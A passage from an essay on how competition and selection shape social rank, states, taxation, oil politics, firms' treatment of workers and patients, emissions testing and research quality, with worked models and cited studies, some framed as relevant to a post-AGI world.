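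Rogers and colleagues compared their predictions with 15 archaeological studies of the spread of unequal societies and found modest support. Two of the studies, including the one on the Levant, contradicted the model. Historical records fit the model's account of shortages better. When consumption in parts of Europe and China fell by 4 to 6 percent, deaths rose by more than 15 percent in some groups and not at all in others, depending on age, sex and class. However, Central Europe's first farmers spread across a wide area without social classes, so migration on that scale did not require inequality.

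### Rank without force

Rank can also last without anyone starving or using force. *Division of Labor, Economic Specialization, and the Evolution of Social Stratification* (Henrich and Boyd, 2008) shows this with a model in which people copy whoever earns more.

Suppose a society consists of two groups, such as clans, and has two kinds of work, high and low. High work might be trade or metalworking, and low work might be herding or field labor. Each person teams up with someone from the other group. Both earn a basic income, and if they do different work, they also produce a surplus, G. The high worker gets a share γ of at least half the surplus, and the low worker gets the rest.

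Let p₁ and p₂ be the proportions of high workers in the two groups. A high worker in group 1 earns γG extra if the partner does low work, which has a probability of 1 − p₂. A low worker earns (1 − γ)G extra with a probability of p₂. On average, high work pays more than low work by

γG(1 − p₂) − (1 − γ)Gp₂ = G(γ − p₂)

People compare incomes within their own group and tend to copy the higher earners. How strongly they respond to a difference in income is β. The mixing rate, m, is the chance that a person moves to the other group and takes a way of working along. In one round, p₁ changes by

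Δp₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)βG(γ − p₂) + m(p₂ − p₁)

The equation for group 2 is the same with the subscripts swapped. If the proportion of high workers is γ in both groups, both kinds of work pay equally well and nothing changes. Suppose chance then raises the proportion in group 1 to γ + x and lowers it in group 2 to γ − x. People in group 1 now meet more low workers, so high work pays them better and more of them take it up. The opposite happens in group 2. Copying widens the gap and mixing narrows it, so that for small gaps

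Δx ≈ x[Gβγ(1 − γ) − 2m]

The two groups separate into a high one and a low one if

Gβγ(1 − γ) > 2m

With G = 50, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.7, the left side is 0.105, so rank appears if m is below 0.0525. A small gap grows by 6.5 percent a round at m = 0.02 and shrinks by 1.5 percent a round at m = 0.06. Henrich and Boyd show that a mixing rate of m is equivalent to learning from the other group with probability 2m, so in this example rank could persist even if people took about one lesson in ten from the other group.

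Members of the low group would earn less if they switched to the better-paid work, so they don't all switch. Nearly all their partners do high work, and two high workers produce no surplus. At γ = 0.7, a low worker with a high partner earns 15 more than he would by switching. At γ = 0.9 he earns only 5 more, so even a few ideas from the other group can outweigh that advantage. A more equal split therefore makes rank easier to sustain.

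The table uses the model's equations with m = 0.01 and the same G and β. Incomes are averages per person, excluding the basic income, and the last column adds the two groups' averages.

| High worker's share (γ) | Rank is stable if m is below | Either group, without rank | Low group, with rank | High group, with rank | Both groups, with rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 46.0 |
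| 0.7 | 0.0525 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 31.6 | 45.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0225 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 32.9 | 36.9 |

At γ = 0.7, even the low group gains from rank, because specialists waste fewer chances to produce a surplus. At γ = 0.9, the low group loses, although the society produces about four times as much surplus as it would without rank. If richer societies win wars, grow faster or attract imitators, as Henrich and Boyd suppose, rank will spread in both cases.

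In the model, the same competition should eventually lead to equal pay for specialists, though they would still belong to separate groups. When high workers take nearly everything, more people in the low group try high work, and more pairs produce nothing extra. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the surplus by more than a fifth, but lowering it further to 0.5 adds less than 2 percent. Competition therefore selects strongly against extreme inequality but only weakly against moderate inequality.

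This prediction holds only if the other parameters stay the same, but competition also favors less mixing. If m falls to zero, nobody in the low group tries high work, and the surplus is 50 however the workers split it, so competition no longer rewards equality. A society that first separates its groups, through marriage rules or marks such as dress and accent, might never come under pressure to pay them equally.

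### Human sacrifice and inherited rank

Henrich and Boyd deliberately left out coercion, but many ranked societies used it. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), Watts, Sheehan and colleagues studied an extreme form of it across 93 traditional cultures that spoke Austronesian languages, a family found from Madagascar to Easter Island. People practiced human sacrifice in 5 of the 20 egalitarian cultures, 17 of the 46 moderately stratified ones and 18 of the 27 highly stratified ones. Chiefs and priests usually ordered the killings, and the victims were typically people of low status, such as slaves, who could not threaten them. Foragers such as the !Kung, by contrast, had killed a man who threatened the others.

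Watts and colleagues used a family tree of the cultures' languages to estimate the order in which the cultures gained and lost each custom. In the histories that fitted best, human sacrifice helped societies keep their ranks once they had them, and made a shift to strictly inherited classes more likely. The method can't rule out a third factor, such as frequent war, that encouraged both sacrifice and rank. The result also concerns how rank lasted inside a society, and doesn't show that societies with human sacrifice outcompeted their neighbors.

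### Taxable grain or shared canals

The first states added officials and regular taxes to rank. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that these states depended on cereals because cereals are easy to tax. Grain ripens above ground at a predictable time, and a collector can measure it, carry it off and store it. A cassava farmer can leave the roots in the soil until the collector has gone. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali tested a similar idea in *The Origin of the State* (2022) and found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, but they found no such effect of fertile land. If they are right, a surplus leads to hierarchy only where somebody can seize it.

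Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring take a more favorable view of early rulers in *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023). They studied southern Iraq, where rivers changed course several times in antiquity. When a river moved away, the fields it left behind needed canals that individual households could not easily build. The researchers found that states formed in these places, people built canals and communities paid tribute. If the first governments had existed mainly to extract food, they should have avoided such places, because the dry land offered a ruler less to take.

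This is good evidence that cooperation helped to found some states, but it comes from one region and doesn't show that the farmers kept benefiting. The canals watered grain, which was easy to tax, and farmers who relied on them could not easily leave. A government that people wanted for its canals could later take much more than the canals cost.

Better crops could also strengthen a state without improving its people's diet. *Ancient Human Height Didn't Track Technology* (2026) reports on a study of 18,457 skeletons from Europe and Asia, which found that technology predicted how densely people lived but not how tall they were. One of the researchers, the economic historian Jörg Baten, gives China as an example in idw's *Stature reveals trends from 7,000 years of economic history* (2026). Farmers there adopted higher-yielding rice in the eleventh century, and the extra food helped the empire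 remain the dominant power. But people had more children, partly for security in old age, so each person had less food and less good-quality protein. Rice can't be the whole explanation for shorter people, though, since Europeans also became shorter from the early Middle Ages to the end of the nineteenth century.

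## States that need soldiers and taxpayers

A larger population gave the Chinese empire more soldiers and taxpayers, which any state with strong rivals needs. Competition between states encouraged some rulers to get them by tying peasants to the land and conscripting their sons, and others to bargain for them by granting their subjects assemblies, legal rights and eventually the vote.

### How war built states

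The historical sociologist Charles Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. His explanation, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), begins with a ruler who wants to defeat his rivals. The ruler has to take men, food and money from people who resist by hiding grain, rioting or refusing to pay. He can crush them or win them over with concessions, such as a say in setting taxes. Either way he needs officials to count, collect and judge, and many of these officials stay on after the war. Rulers who were bad at raising men and supplies tended to lose their land to rivals who were better at it.

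How subjects fared depended on what the ruler needed and who had it. Russia and Brandenburg had few rich towns, so their rulers took recruits by force and gave landlords power over the peasants in return for service. Rulers in the Dutch Republic and Venice depended on money from merchants, who could move it elsewhere, and the merchants got a large share in government. England and France combined strong armies with commercial wealth, and Tilly thought states that did so eventually won most wars. But Russia survived for centuries with serfdom, so competition between states did not require good treatment of the majority.

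Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compares the state's protection to a protection racket, because a king's own wars often created the dangers he offered to defend people from.

Europe may also be a poor guide to other places. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, argues that states elsewhere formed much faster and under strong outside pressure. A ruler who gets weapons and loans from a foreign power has less need to bargain with his own subjects.

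### A simulation of war and large states

Turchin and colleagues tested the link between war and large states in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometers across and simulated the years from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each square of farmland starts as its own state. States attack their neighbors, and those with more of the institutions that hold large societies together are more likely to win. The winner takes over the loser's square and may impose its institutions there.

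These institutions take resources to maintain, so squares on the simulated map lose them more easily than they gain them, and the institutions become common only where war is intense. Mountains make attacks harder. Chariots, cavalry and other military technologies make war more intense, and in the simulation they spread outward from farmland bordering the Eurasian steppe.

The researchers compared the simulation's results with historical maps of large states, century by century. The simulation accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where and when such states existed. A version without the spread of military technology accounted for only 16 percent.

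That is a close fit for such a simple model, but neighboring squares are not independent evidence, because one empire can cover hundreds of them. Anything else that spread from the edge of the steppe, such as trade, might produce a similar map. The simulation also doesn't measure how people lived. An honest court and a brutal system of conscription would count equally if both helped hold a large state together.

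### Roads and tax collectors

Tilly assumed that war drove rulers to take more from their subjects. Butcher and Griffiths (2020) object in *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* that rulers also try to take as much as they can in peacetime. In their view, direct taxation spread mainly because economic growth and better transport made it worth the expense.

Their model compares two ways of getting resources from a province. Let D be everything the province could yield and t the share that the central ruler can demand, which depends on his chance of winning a war against it. He can let local rulers collect the money and send it on, but they keep some of it, so only a fraction m arrives. Or he can send his own collectors, at a fixed cost d for garrisons, roads and offices. Direct taxation pays better if

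(1 − m)tD > d

Suppose D is 100, t is 40 percent and m is 70 percent. Tribute then brings in 28, while the ruler's own collectors bring in 40 minus their cost, so they are worth sending if they cost less than 12. If better roads reduce the cost from 20 to 8, the ruler should switch to collectors, whether or not he is at war. An expensive war makes him want the money more, but it doesn't change which method brings in more.

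Butcher and Griffiths compare two states that both faced growing competition around 1800. In the Oyo Empire in West Africa, where travel was slow and difficult, rulers continued to live off tribute, such as the cowries, coral, cloth and slaves that Dahomey sent every year. In Mysore, in southern India, where people and goods moved more easily, the government replaced middlemen who collected taxes for profit with agents who answered to the capital. Butcher and Griffiths conclude that competition can speed up centralization, but only where direct rule is already attractive.

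Two cases can't settle the matter, and British history fits Tilly's account better. Parliament introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for war with France and abolished it in 1816, the year after Waterloo. If the government had always taken as much as it could, it would have kept the tax. War seems to have changed what taxpayers would tolerate.

The effect of direct rule on ordinary people is uncertain in either account. In the example, the province gives up 40 instead of 28. But if local lords had already been collecting 40 from the peasants and keeping 12, the peasants would pay the same as before.

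### Why a settled ruler leaves something behind

A greedy ruler can have good reasons to let his subjects prosper, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had read about Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but was popular because he kept roving bandits away. A bandit passing through takes everything, since the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. Farmers who expect this grow little. A bandit who settles down and drives off the others can collect every year, so he gains by leaving the farmers enough to keep producing.

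Suppose farmers would produce 100 if they paid no tax, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. A rate of 80 percent brings the ruler 16, because output falls to 20. A rate of 50 percent brings in 25, the most he can get. At that rate he receives half of any extra harvest, so he will build a canal that costs 10 if it adds more than 20 to output. He won't build one that adds only 15, although the country as a whole would be better off with it.

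Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, describes many of the states that have existed as the property of a ruler who maximizes taxes minus the costs of governing. He argues that such states are likely to become the dominant form wherever order emerges from anarchy. Such a ruler has a reason to protect the harvest and keep farmers healthy enough to bring it in, but no similar reason to let them criticize him.

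Rivals can make such a ruler treat people worse. If the canal costs 10 and brings him 3 a year, he will build it if he expects to rule for a decade, but not if he expects a neighbor to depose him in two years. In the second case, he may even seize the farmers' seed. Konrad and Skaperdas model a different danger in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (2012). When several lords compete for peasants to exploit, their fighting uses up the gains from keeping order, and the peasants can end up worse off than with no state.

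Competition helps subjects more if they can move. *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* presents a model in which rulers have to provide public goods, such as roads and schools, to keep workers and capital from leaving. Competition for residents partly replaces democracy, because citizens have less reason to fight for the vote and rulers have less reason to refuse it. Since the Second World War, countries whose neighbors were financially open have had fewer changes in their level of democracy. This matches the prediction, but it is indirect evidence that rulers treated people well. Financial openness also measures how freely money can move, and people with capital can usually send it abroad more easily than workers can emigrate.

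### When armies needed millions of men

A large army on foot soon ate all the food within reach, and the horses that pulled its supply wagons had to eat too. Railways removed much of this limit. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) uses data on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 to show that railways made it possible to field and supply mass armies in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could deliver explosives accurately from a distance made such armies less useful, and they shrank.

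The French Revolution made little difference to overall mobilization in these data, although historians often treat its mass conscription of 1793 as the start of the mass army. If ideas about citizenship had created mass armies, those ideas could also explain why soldiers won political rights. The importance of railways makes it more plausible that the need for soldiers came first. In the earlier model's terms, railways strengthened feedback by making ordinary men more valuable to their states.

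Some of those men then got the vote. In 1918 Britain extended it to all men over 21 and most women over 30, and the electorate rose from under 8 million to more than 21 million. In 1971, while young men were being drafted for Vietnam, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18. Campaigners had long argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

But the vote also spread without mass war. France gave it to all men in 1848, New Zealand gave it to women in 1893, and the Netherlands gave it to all men in 1917 while staying neutral in the First World War. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without letting its soldiers vote in free elections.

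Fear of revolution may also have led governments to reform voting. Aidt and Jensen tested this in *Workers of the World Unite!* (2014), which covers voting reforms from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat to each government by revolutionary events in neighboring countries, since a country's own unrest might result from a refusal to reform. They found strong evidence that the threat of revolution led to reform and some evidence that war did. The two causes are hard to separate, because a government that trains and arms millions of men needs them to fight its enemies but also has to fear that they will rebel, as Russian soldiers did in 1917.

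The evidence on taxes is stronger. The top US income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. It compares how they changed in countries that mobilized for mass war, or extended the vote, with how they changed over the same years in countries that did not. Mass mobilization was followed by much higher taxes on large inheritances, while extending the vote had little effect.

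This is surprising, since one might expect poor voters to tax the rich as soon as they can. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage explain it by people's ideas about fairness. If the state forces poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profit from the war, heavy taxes on the rich look like compensation. People at the time called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. The need for money can't be the whole explanation, because governments could have raised more of it from ordinary people.

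The wars that brought these gains also killed many soldiers. About nine million died in the First World War, and they did not benefit from higher taxes on their employers' estates. A state that needs men as soldiers has a reason to keep them fit, loyal and willing to fight, but it also has a reason to send them where they are likely to die.

As mass armies declined, some of the gains faded. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its top income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. This fits the theory only loosely, because governments also cut taxes to attract investment and because many economists had come to think that high rates did harm. But no established democracy took the vote away from ordinary men when it stopped drafting them. People who have the vote can use it to protect that right, so a right that rulers granted out of need can outlast the need,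 at least for the half century observed so far.

### Oil instead of taxes

A government with enough oil can pay its officials and police without taxing its people much. The political scientist Michael Ross tested whether this hurts democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: people demand less say in government when taxes are low and spending is generous, oil money pays for repression, and oil wealth doesn't bring the education and factory jobs that help people organize. In *The Oil Curse* (2012) he calculated that oil states had become 50 percent more likely than other states to be autocratic.

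Haber and Menaldo reached a contrary result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil states may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. To remove such lasting differences, they compared each country with its own past, using data on 168 countries from as early as 1800. Countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

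Haber and Menaldo also estimated what would have happened without the oil, using the average path of similar countries without it as a guide. Oil could hold a country back without making it more autocratic than before. If its neighbors became democracies while it remained a dictatorship, comparing it only with its own past would miss the loss. Haber and Menaldo found no such loss.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross replied that oil's political effect changed during that long period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then governments took over the industry, and the price soared. Using the same data but estimating the effect separately for recent decades, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. This fits the theory, which concerns money that rulers control, but the finding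 rests on a shorter period and fewer transitions.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, because every town has the same national laws. Luis Martínez made such a comparison in Colombia in *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2023). The country's municipalities, of which there are about 1,100, collect property tax and, if they produce oil, receive royalties. Property tax revenue rises when officials update the land register, because owners then pay tax on a more realistic value. Royalties rise with the world price of oil, which no mayor controls. Martínez could therefore track how public services changed after each kind of increase.

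Extra tax revenue improved local services such as schooling, health care and water supply more than extra royalties did. Elected mayors received both kinds of money, so the difference was not between democracy and dictatorship. Residents know what they pay in property tax and may watch more closely how a mayor spends it. Unstable oil prices could also explain part of the gap, because a mayor can't safely hire teachers with royalties that may vanish next year. Residents paid the extra taxes themselves, so the better services were not pure gain.

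Brazilian towns wasted oil money in a similar way. Caselli and Michaels reported in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013) that towns with large oil revenues recorded much more spending on housing, schools and other services, but residents saw little improvement.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on power after AI replaces most workers, relies on the claim that resource-rich states neglect their citizens. The local studies support one version of this claim, that officials spend oil money less well than tax money. Whether oil keeps dictators in power is less certain. Norway was a rich democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

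### When a new technology rewards harsher rule

Railways increased rulers' need for ordinary people, but other technologies may reduce it. Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe, developed this idea in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). If competition is strong enough, states must replace uncompetitive institutions or disappear, however well those institutions serve their people. A technology that looks harmless can therefore lower welfare by favoring institutions that treat people badly.

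Suppose a state survives only if its strength is within two points of the strongest state's. With the old technology, the best arrangement has a strength of 10 and gives citizens a welfare of 6. A new technology makes two more arrangements possible. One has a strength of 10 and a welfare of 8, and the other has a strength of 14 and a welfare of 4. Every state could now raise welfare to 8. But if one state adopts the stronger arrangement, the others need a strength of at least 12 to survive, so they must adopt it too, and welfare falls to 4 everywhere.

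Selection between states helps citizens when the new arrangement that makes a state strongest is also good for them. The Intelligence Curse suggests that most technologies have favored such arrangements, and that industrial states grew strong partly by educating people and leaving them free to invent and trade.

Its account of the paper's ancient examples contrasts bronze, which concentrated power, with iron, which spread it. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, so massed infantry replaced the chariots, and economic inequality fell. But the gains went mainly to those who fought. Athens and Rome, which both relied on citizen infantry with iron weapons, also kept large numbers of slaves. The effect of gunpowder is less clear. A reader's comment on the political economy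 blog Broadstreet points out that firearms should in theory have spread power, while expensive cannons should have concentrated it.

Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours how competition limits choice. He added to the older saying that technology merely opens a door, arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Rulers can foresee defeat and change their institutions before it happens.

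Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government put gunmaking under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Dafoe overstates the result when he says that the Japanese lost the technology, since some workshops kept making matchlocks, but Japan did fall far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what their guns could do and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to copy Western industry and arms. Because Japan was surrounded by sea, it had time that a state on the open steppe would not have had.

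Competition both helped and harmed the Japanese. The new government made schooling compulsory in 1872, ended the samurai's legal privileges and let commoners choose their occupations. It also introduced conscription in 1873, and villagers rioted against what they called a blood tax. The technology of the time required educated workers and large armies, so the reforms included both schooling and the draft.

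*Technological Change and the International System (2021)* offers broader evidence that, over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. Governments promoted technology partly because they feared their rivals. This supports MacInnes and Dafoe's claim that competition pushes states to adopt new technologies, but not their claim that those technologies favored harsher rule.

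MacInnes presented the argument in July 2025 at a workshop on society after artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work. Schaeffer (2025), who heard the talk, wondered in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* whether it was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The separate steps are close to truisms. The argument is interesting only if the most competitive institutions are often bad for people and competition with rivals leaves states little room to choose others. Dafoe himself accepts that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, though he thinks warnings about falling behind a rival still lead governments to reform.

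### Whether two rivals can hold back

Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, gave the next talk, which *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls a direct rebuttal of the claim about room to choose. Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when their success depends on what others do. He argued that under certain conditions, such as competition between only two states, there is an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. In an equilibrium, neither state gains by changing its behavior alone.

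A simple game, invented for illustration, shows how this is possible. Two states each choose between protecting their citizens and cutting protections to gain strength. If both protect their citizens, each government gets 10 points a round. If both cut protections, each gets 7, because neither gains an advantage and both have unhappier citizens. If only one cuts them, it gets 13 and the other gets 2.

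In a single round, each government does better by cutting, whatever the other does. If the rivalry continues, each can promise to protect its citizens as long as the other does, and to cut in every later round if the other cuts. If δ is the chance of another round, protecting citizens is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, and cutting first is worth 13 + 7δ/(1 − δ). Protection is at least as good as cutting first if δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.8, for example, protection is worth 50 and cutting first is worth 41.

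The same game has a second equilibrium in which both states always cut protections, because neither gains by being the only one to stop. So the game shows only that welfare can survive competition, which is consistent with MacInnes and Dafoe's claim that competition sometimes erodes it.

Restraint is harder to maintain when there are more states. If each state has a 95 percent chance of keeping its protections in a given round, two states will both keep them 90 percent of the time, but twenty states will all keep them only 36 percent of the time. If a single harsh state can force the others to follow, restraint among twenty states will probably fail quickly. With many rivals, it is also harder to tell which state cut its protections first and to retaliate against it without hurting the others.

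Even two states need time to respond to each other. If one can conquer the other at once by cutting protections, the loser never gets to retaliate. Each government must also be able to see what the other is doing, which is easier with a published labor law than with a secret police force. The figures of 10 and 7 hold only if governments lose something when their citizens suffer. Rulers who get their revenue from oil and face no elections might be as happy if both states ruled harshly as if both protected their citizens, and then the threat of retaliation would not restrain them.

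## Companies and research laboratories under competition

Companies, like states, can find it hard to treat people well when their rivals don't. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argues that competition can spread practices that people usually blame on greed, such as child labor, bribery and misleading accounts, even among owners who dislike them.

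Suppose a factory makes 100,000 pairs of shoes a year, at a cost of $10 a pair with adult workers or $9 with children. At a price of $11, an owner who hires only adults earns $100,000 and gives up another $100,000 for the sake of conscience. If rivals hire children and the price falls to $10, the same owner earns nothing. At $9.50 the factory loses $50,000 a year and will eventually close.

If factories that refuse to hire children close, that is selection between organizations. But many owners will start hiring children before their factories close, because people spend less on a clear conscience as their incomes fall. That change comes from managers' decisions rather than from selection. Shleifer's argument allows for both. Basu's *When Competition Corrupts* models only the closures. In the model, firms that bribe their way out of environmental rules have lower costs, and honest firms disappear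 once competition is strong enough.

Shleifer nevertheless expects competition to improve conduct in the long run. He argues that it makes societies richer, and that richer people will pay more for ethical behavior, both as customers and through law enforcement, and become less tribal in their moral views. He offers little evidence for this. Child labor is rarer in rich countries, but those countries also ban it and have schools, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to income alone. Shleifer adds that a job may leave a child better off if the alternative is hunger. In that case, child labor isn't harmful in the sense used here.

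### Companies that outlast safer ones

The most direct evidence that companies can gain by harming their workers comes from Oregon. For *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), Mark Pagell and colleagues followed more than 100,000 organizations over 25 years. They counted injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least three days or seemed likely to cause permanent disability, since employers can't easily hide these. According to Fisher College of Business's *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, organizations with such injuries survived up to 56 percent longer than those without, the opposite of what most of the researchers had expected.

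Large, old companies gained the most, while those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. Costly injuries were more likely to threaten the survival of young or fast-growing companies. In the earlier model's terms, feedback protected workers better in small and young companies than in established ones.

The study measures survival, which is the right outcome for a test of selection, but the injuries may not be why companies survived. A busy sawmill has more accidents than a failing one, and a company that stays open longer has more time to record an injury. The researchers controlled for industry, growth and output per worker, sometimes using rough substitutes for these measures, but their data couldn't show how poor safety would help a company survive.

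Managers can also make a workplace more dangerous to meet a short-term target. According to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?*, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that injuries rose at US companies under pressure to meet earnings forecasts, and they linked the rise to heavier workloads. This can happen without safer companies failing, because managers are changing how an existing company operates.

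### Deaths in nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and try to sell them later at a profit. They owned less than 1 percent of skilled nursing facilities in the United States in 2005 and 9 percent in 2015, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). Patients count as members of a nursing home because they live under its rules.

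In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that going to a nursing home owned by a private equity firm raised patients' risk of dying during their stay or in the following 90 days by 11 percent, or about 11 more deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred.

The researchers studied 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients, usually there after a hospital procedure. Private equity firms had bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the data. The researchers compared each of these homes before and after its sale, so that lasting differences between homes would not affect the result. But the homes took in healthier patients after a sale, which hid much of the harm. Without a correction for this, deaths seemed to rise by only about 2 percent.

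Gupta and colleagues used distance to separate the effect of the nursing home from the effect of who went there. People tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, and living closer to one owned by private equity was not visibly related to how ill they were. This correction gave the figure of 11 percent. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10 percent and the total at 20,150 deaths over twelve years.

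After a private equity firm bought a nursing home, nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient. Patients were less mobile and had more pain. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. But the homes also hired more registered nurses, who handle the most medical parts of the work, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. These figures apply only to the kind of home that private equity firms chose to buy, which tended to be large and urban.

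These homes changed how they operated under new owners. Selection may also have contributed, because private equity firms were taking over homes from other owners and running them in their own way. But selection would explain the harm only if cutting care helped the firms expand, and cheap loans or valuable land could explain their expansion just as well.

Competition was probably not to blame either. The average home gets 75 percent of its revenue from the government, and patients respond little or not at all to published quality ratings. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, 2026) found that private equity homes competed harder than others where rivals were strong and took more advantage of their market power where rivals were weak. According to UCLA Anderson Review, an earlier version of the study found that private equity ownership cut staff spending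 in less competitive markets by 4.3 percent of the average. Private equity owners also responded more than others to a policy that helped people compare homes. A stronger drive for profit can help or hurt patients, depending on whether better care brings in more money. Muir's hens and Wade's beetles likewise fared differently because the two men selected for different traits.

### Inspectors who pass dirty cars

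Customers can also push companies toward harm. Private emissions-testing stations in New York State can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail, but not by charging less, because the state sets the price. Most stations also repair cars, and a driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 stations. On average, 93 percent of cars passed, and each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised that share by just under 0.1 percentage point. Each rival therefore led stations to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

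The effect is small, but two details suggest that competition caused it. Stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby. The effect was also almost absent for cars newer than model year 2000, whose tests were harder to manipulate than those of older cars.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each local market. When a new rival arrived, the chance that an older car would pass its combined emissions and safety inspection at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so stations failed about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution rose by about 20 percent. The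 effect was strongest where the new rival ended a monopoly, which probably explains why it was small in New York, where many stations already had rivals.

Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before the new station opened. No strict station had yet lost customers to it, so managers must have become more lenient because they expected competition. In New York, 40 percent of new stations stopped testing within a year. That is enough turnover for selection to have a large effect, but the pass rates don't show whether strict stations were more likely to close. Leniency can also spread as firms grow. *Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents* (2024), a master's thesis on the Chilean market, reports that firms learned how to distort their pass rates and carried the practice into other markets.

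The drivers got what they wanted. The harm fell on people who breathed the air, most of whom did not work at the stations. The state's purpose in licensing the stations also suffered.

### Forty-five experiments on competition and morals

Competition might also make people less moral in general, even where cheating or meanness doesn't help them win. To test this, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked 45 research teams each to design an online experiment, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. In one, participants earned money for each puzzle they reported solving. Some could also win a bonus by reporting more than another participant, and the researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another, some participants competed for a prize in a simple task, and then everyone decided how much to give to charity.

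On average, competition made behavior slightly less moral. The difference was about 0.085 standard deviations, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. A randomly chosen person who had competed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Results varied widely between designs, and in two of them competition seemed to make people behave better. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly gave no clear evidence of harm.

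The stakes in the experiments were low and the participants were strangers, so the effect could be larger at work. But the experiments also leave out the most important part of Shleifer's argument, because nobody in them went out of business for behaving well. Companies run by the most scrupulous people could close even if nobody's morals changed.

### Laboratories selected for publications

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows how selection alone could make research less reliable. It simulates 100 laboratories that compete to publish. None of the researchers cheats, and no laboratory changes its methods to get ahead.

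Only one new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory's power, W, is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and measures how careful its methods are. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of a positive result is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

so careful laboratories make fewer false discoveries. But careful work is slow. The chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given round is

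h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. If laboratories test only new hypotheses, each publishes on average

h(0.1W + 0.9α)

papers a round. The table applies these equations to laboratories with a power of 80 percent.

| Effort (e) | Positive results when the hypothesis is false | Studies per 100 rounds | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
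|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62.5 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 76.5 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 88% |

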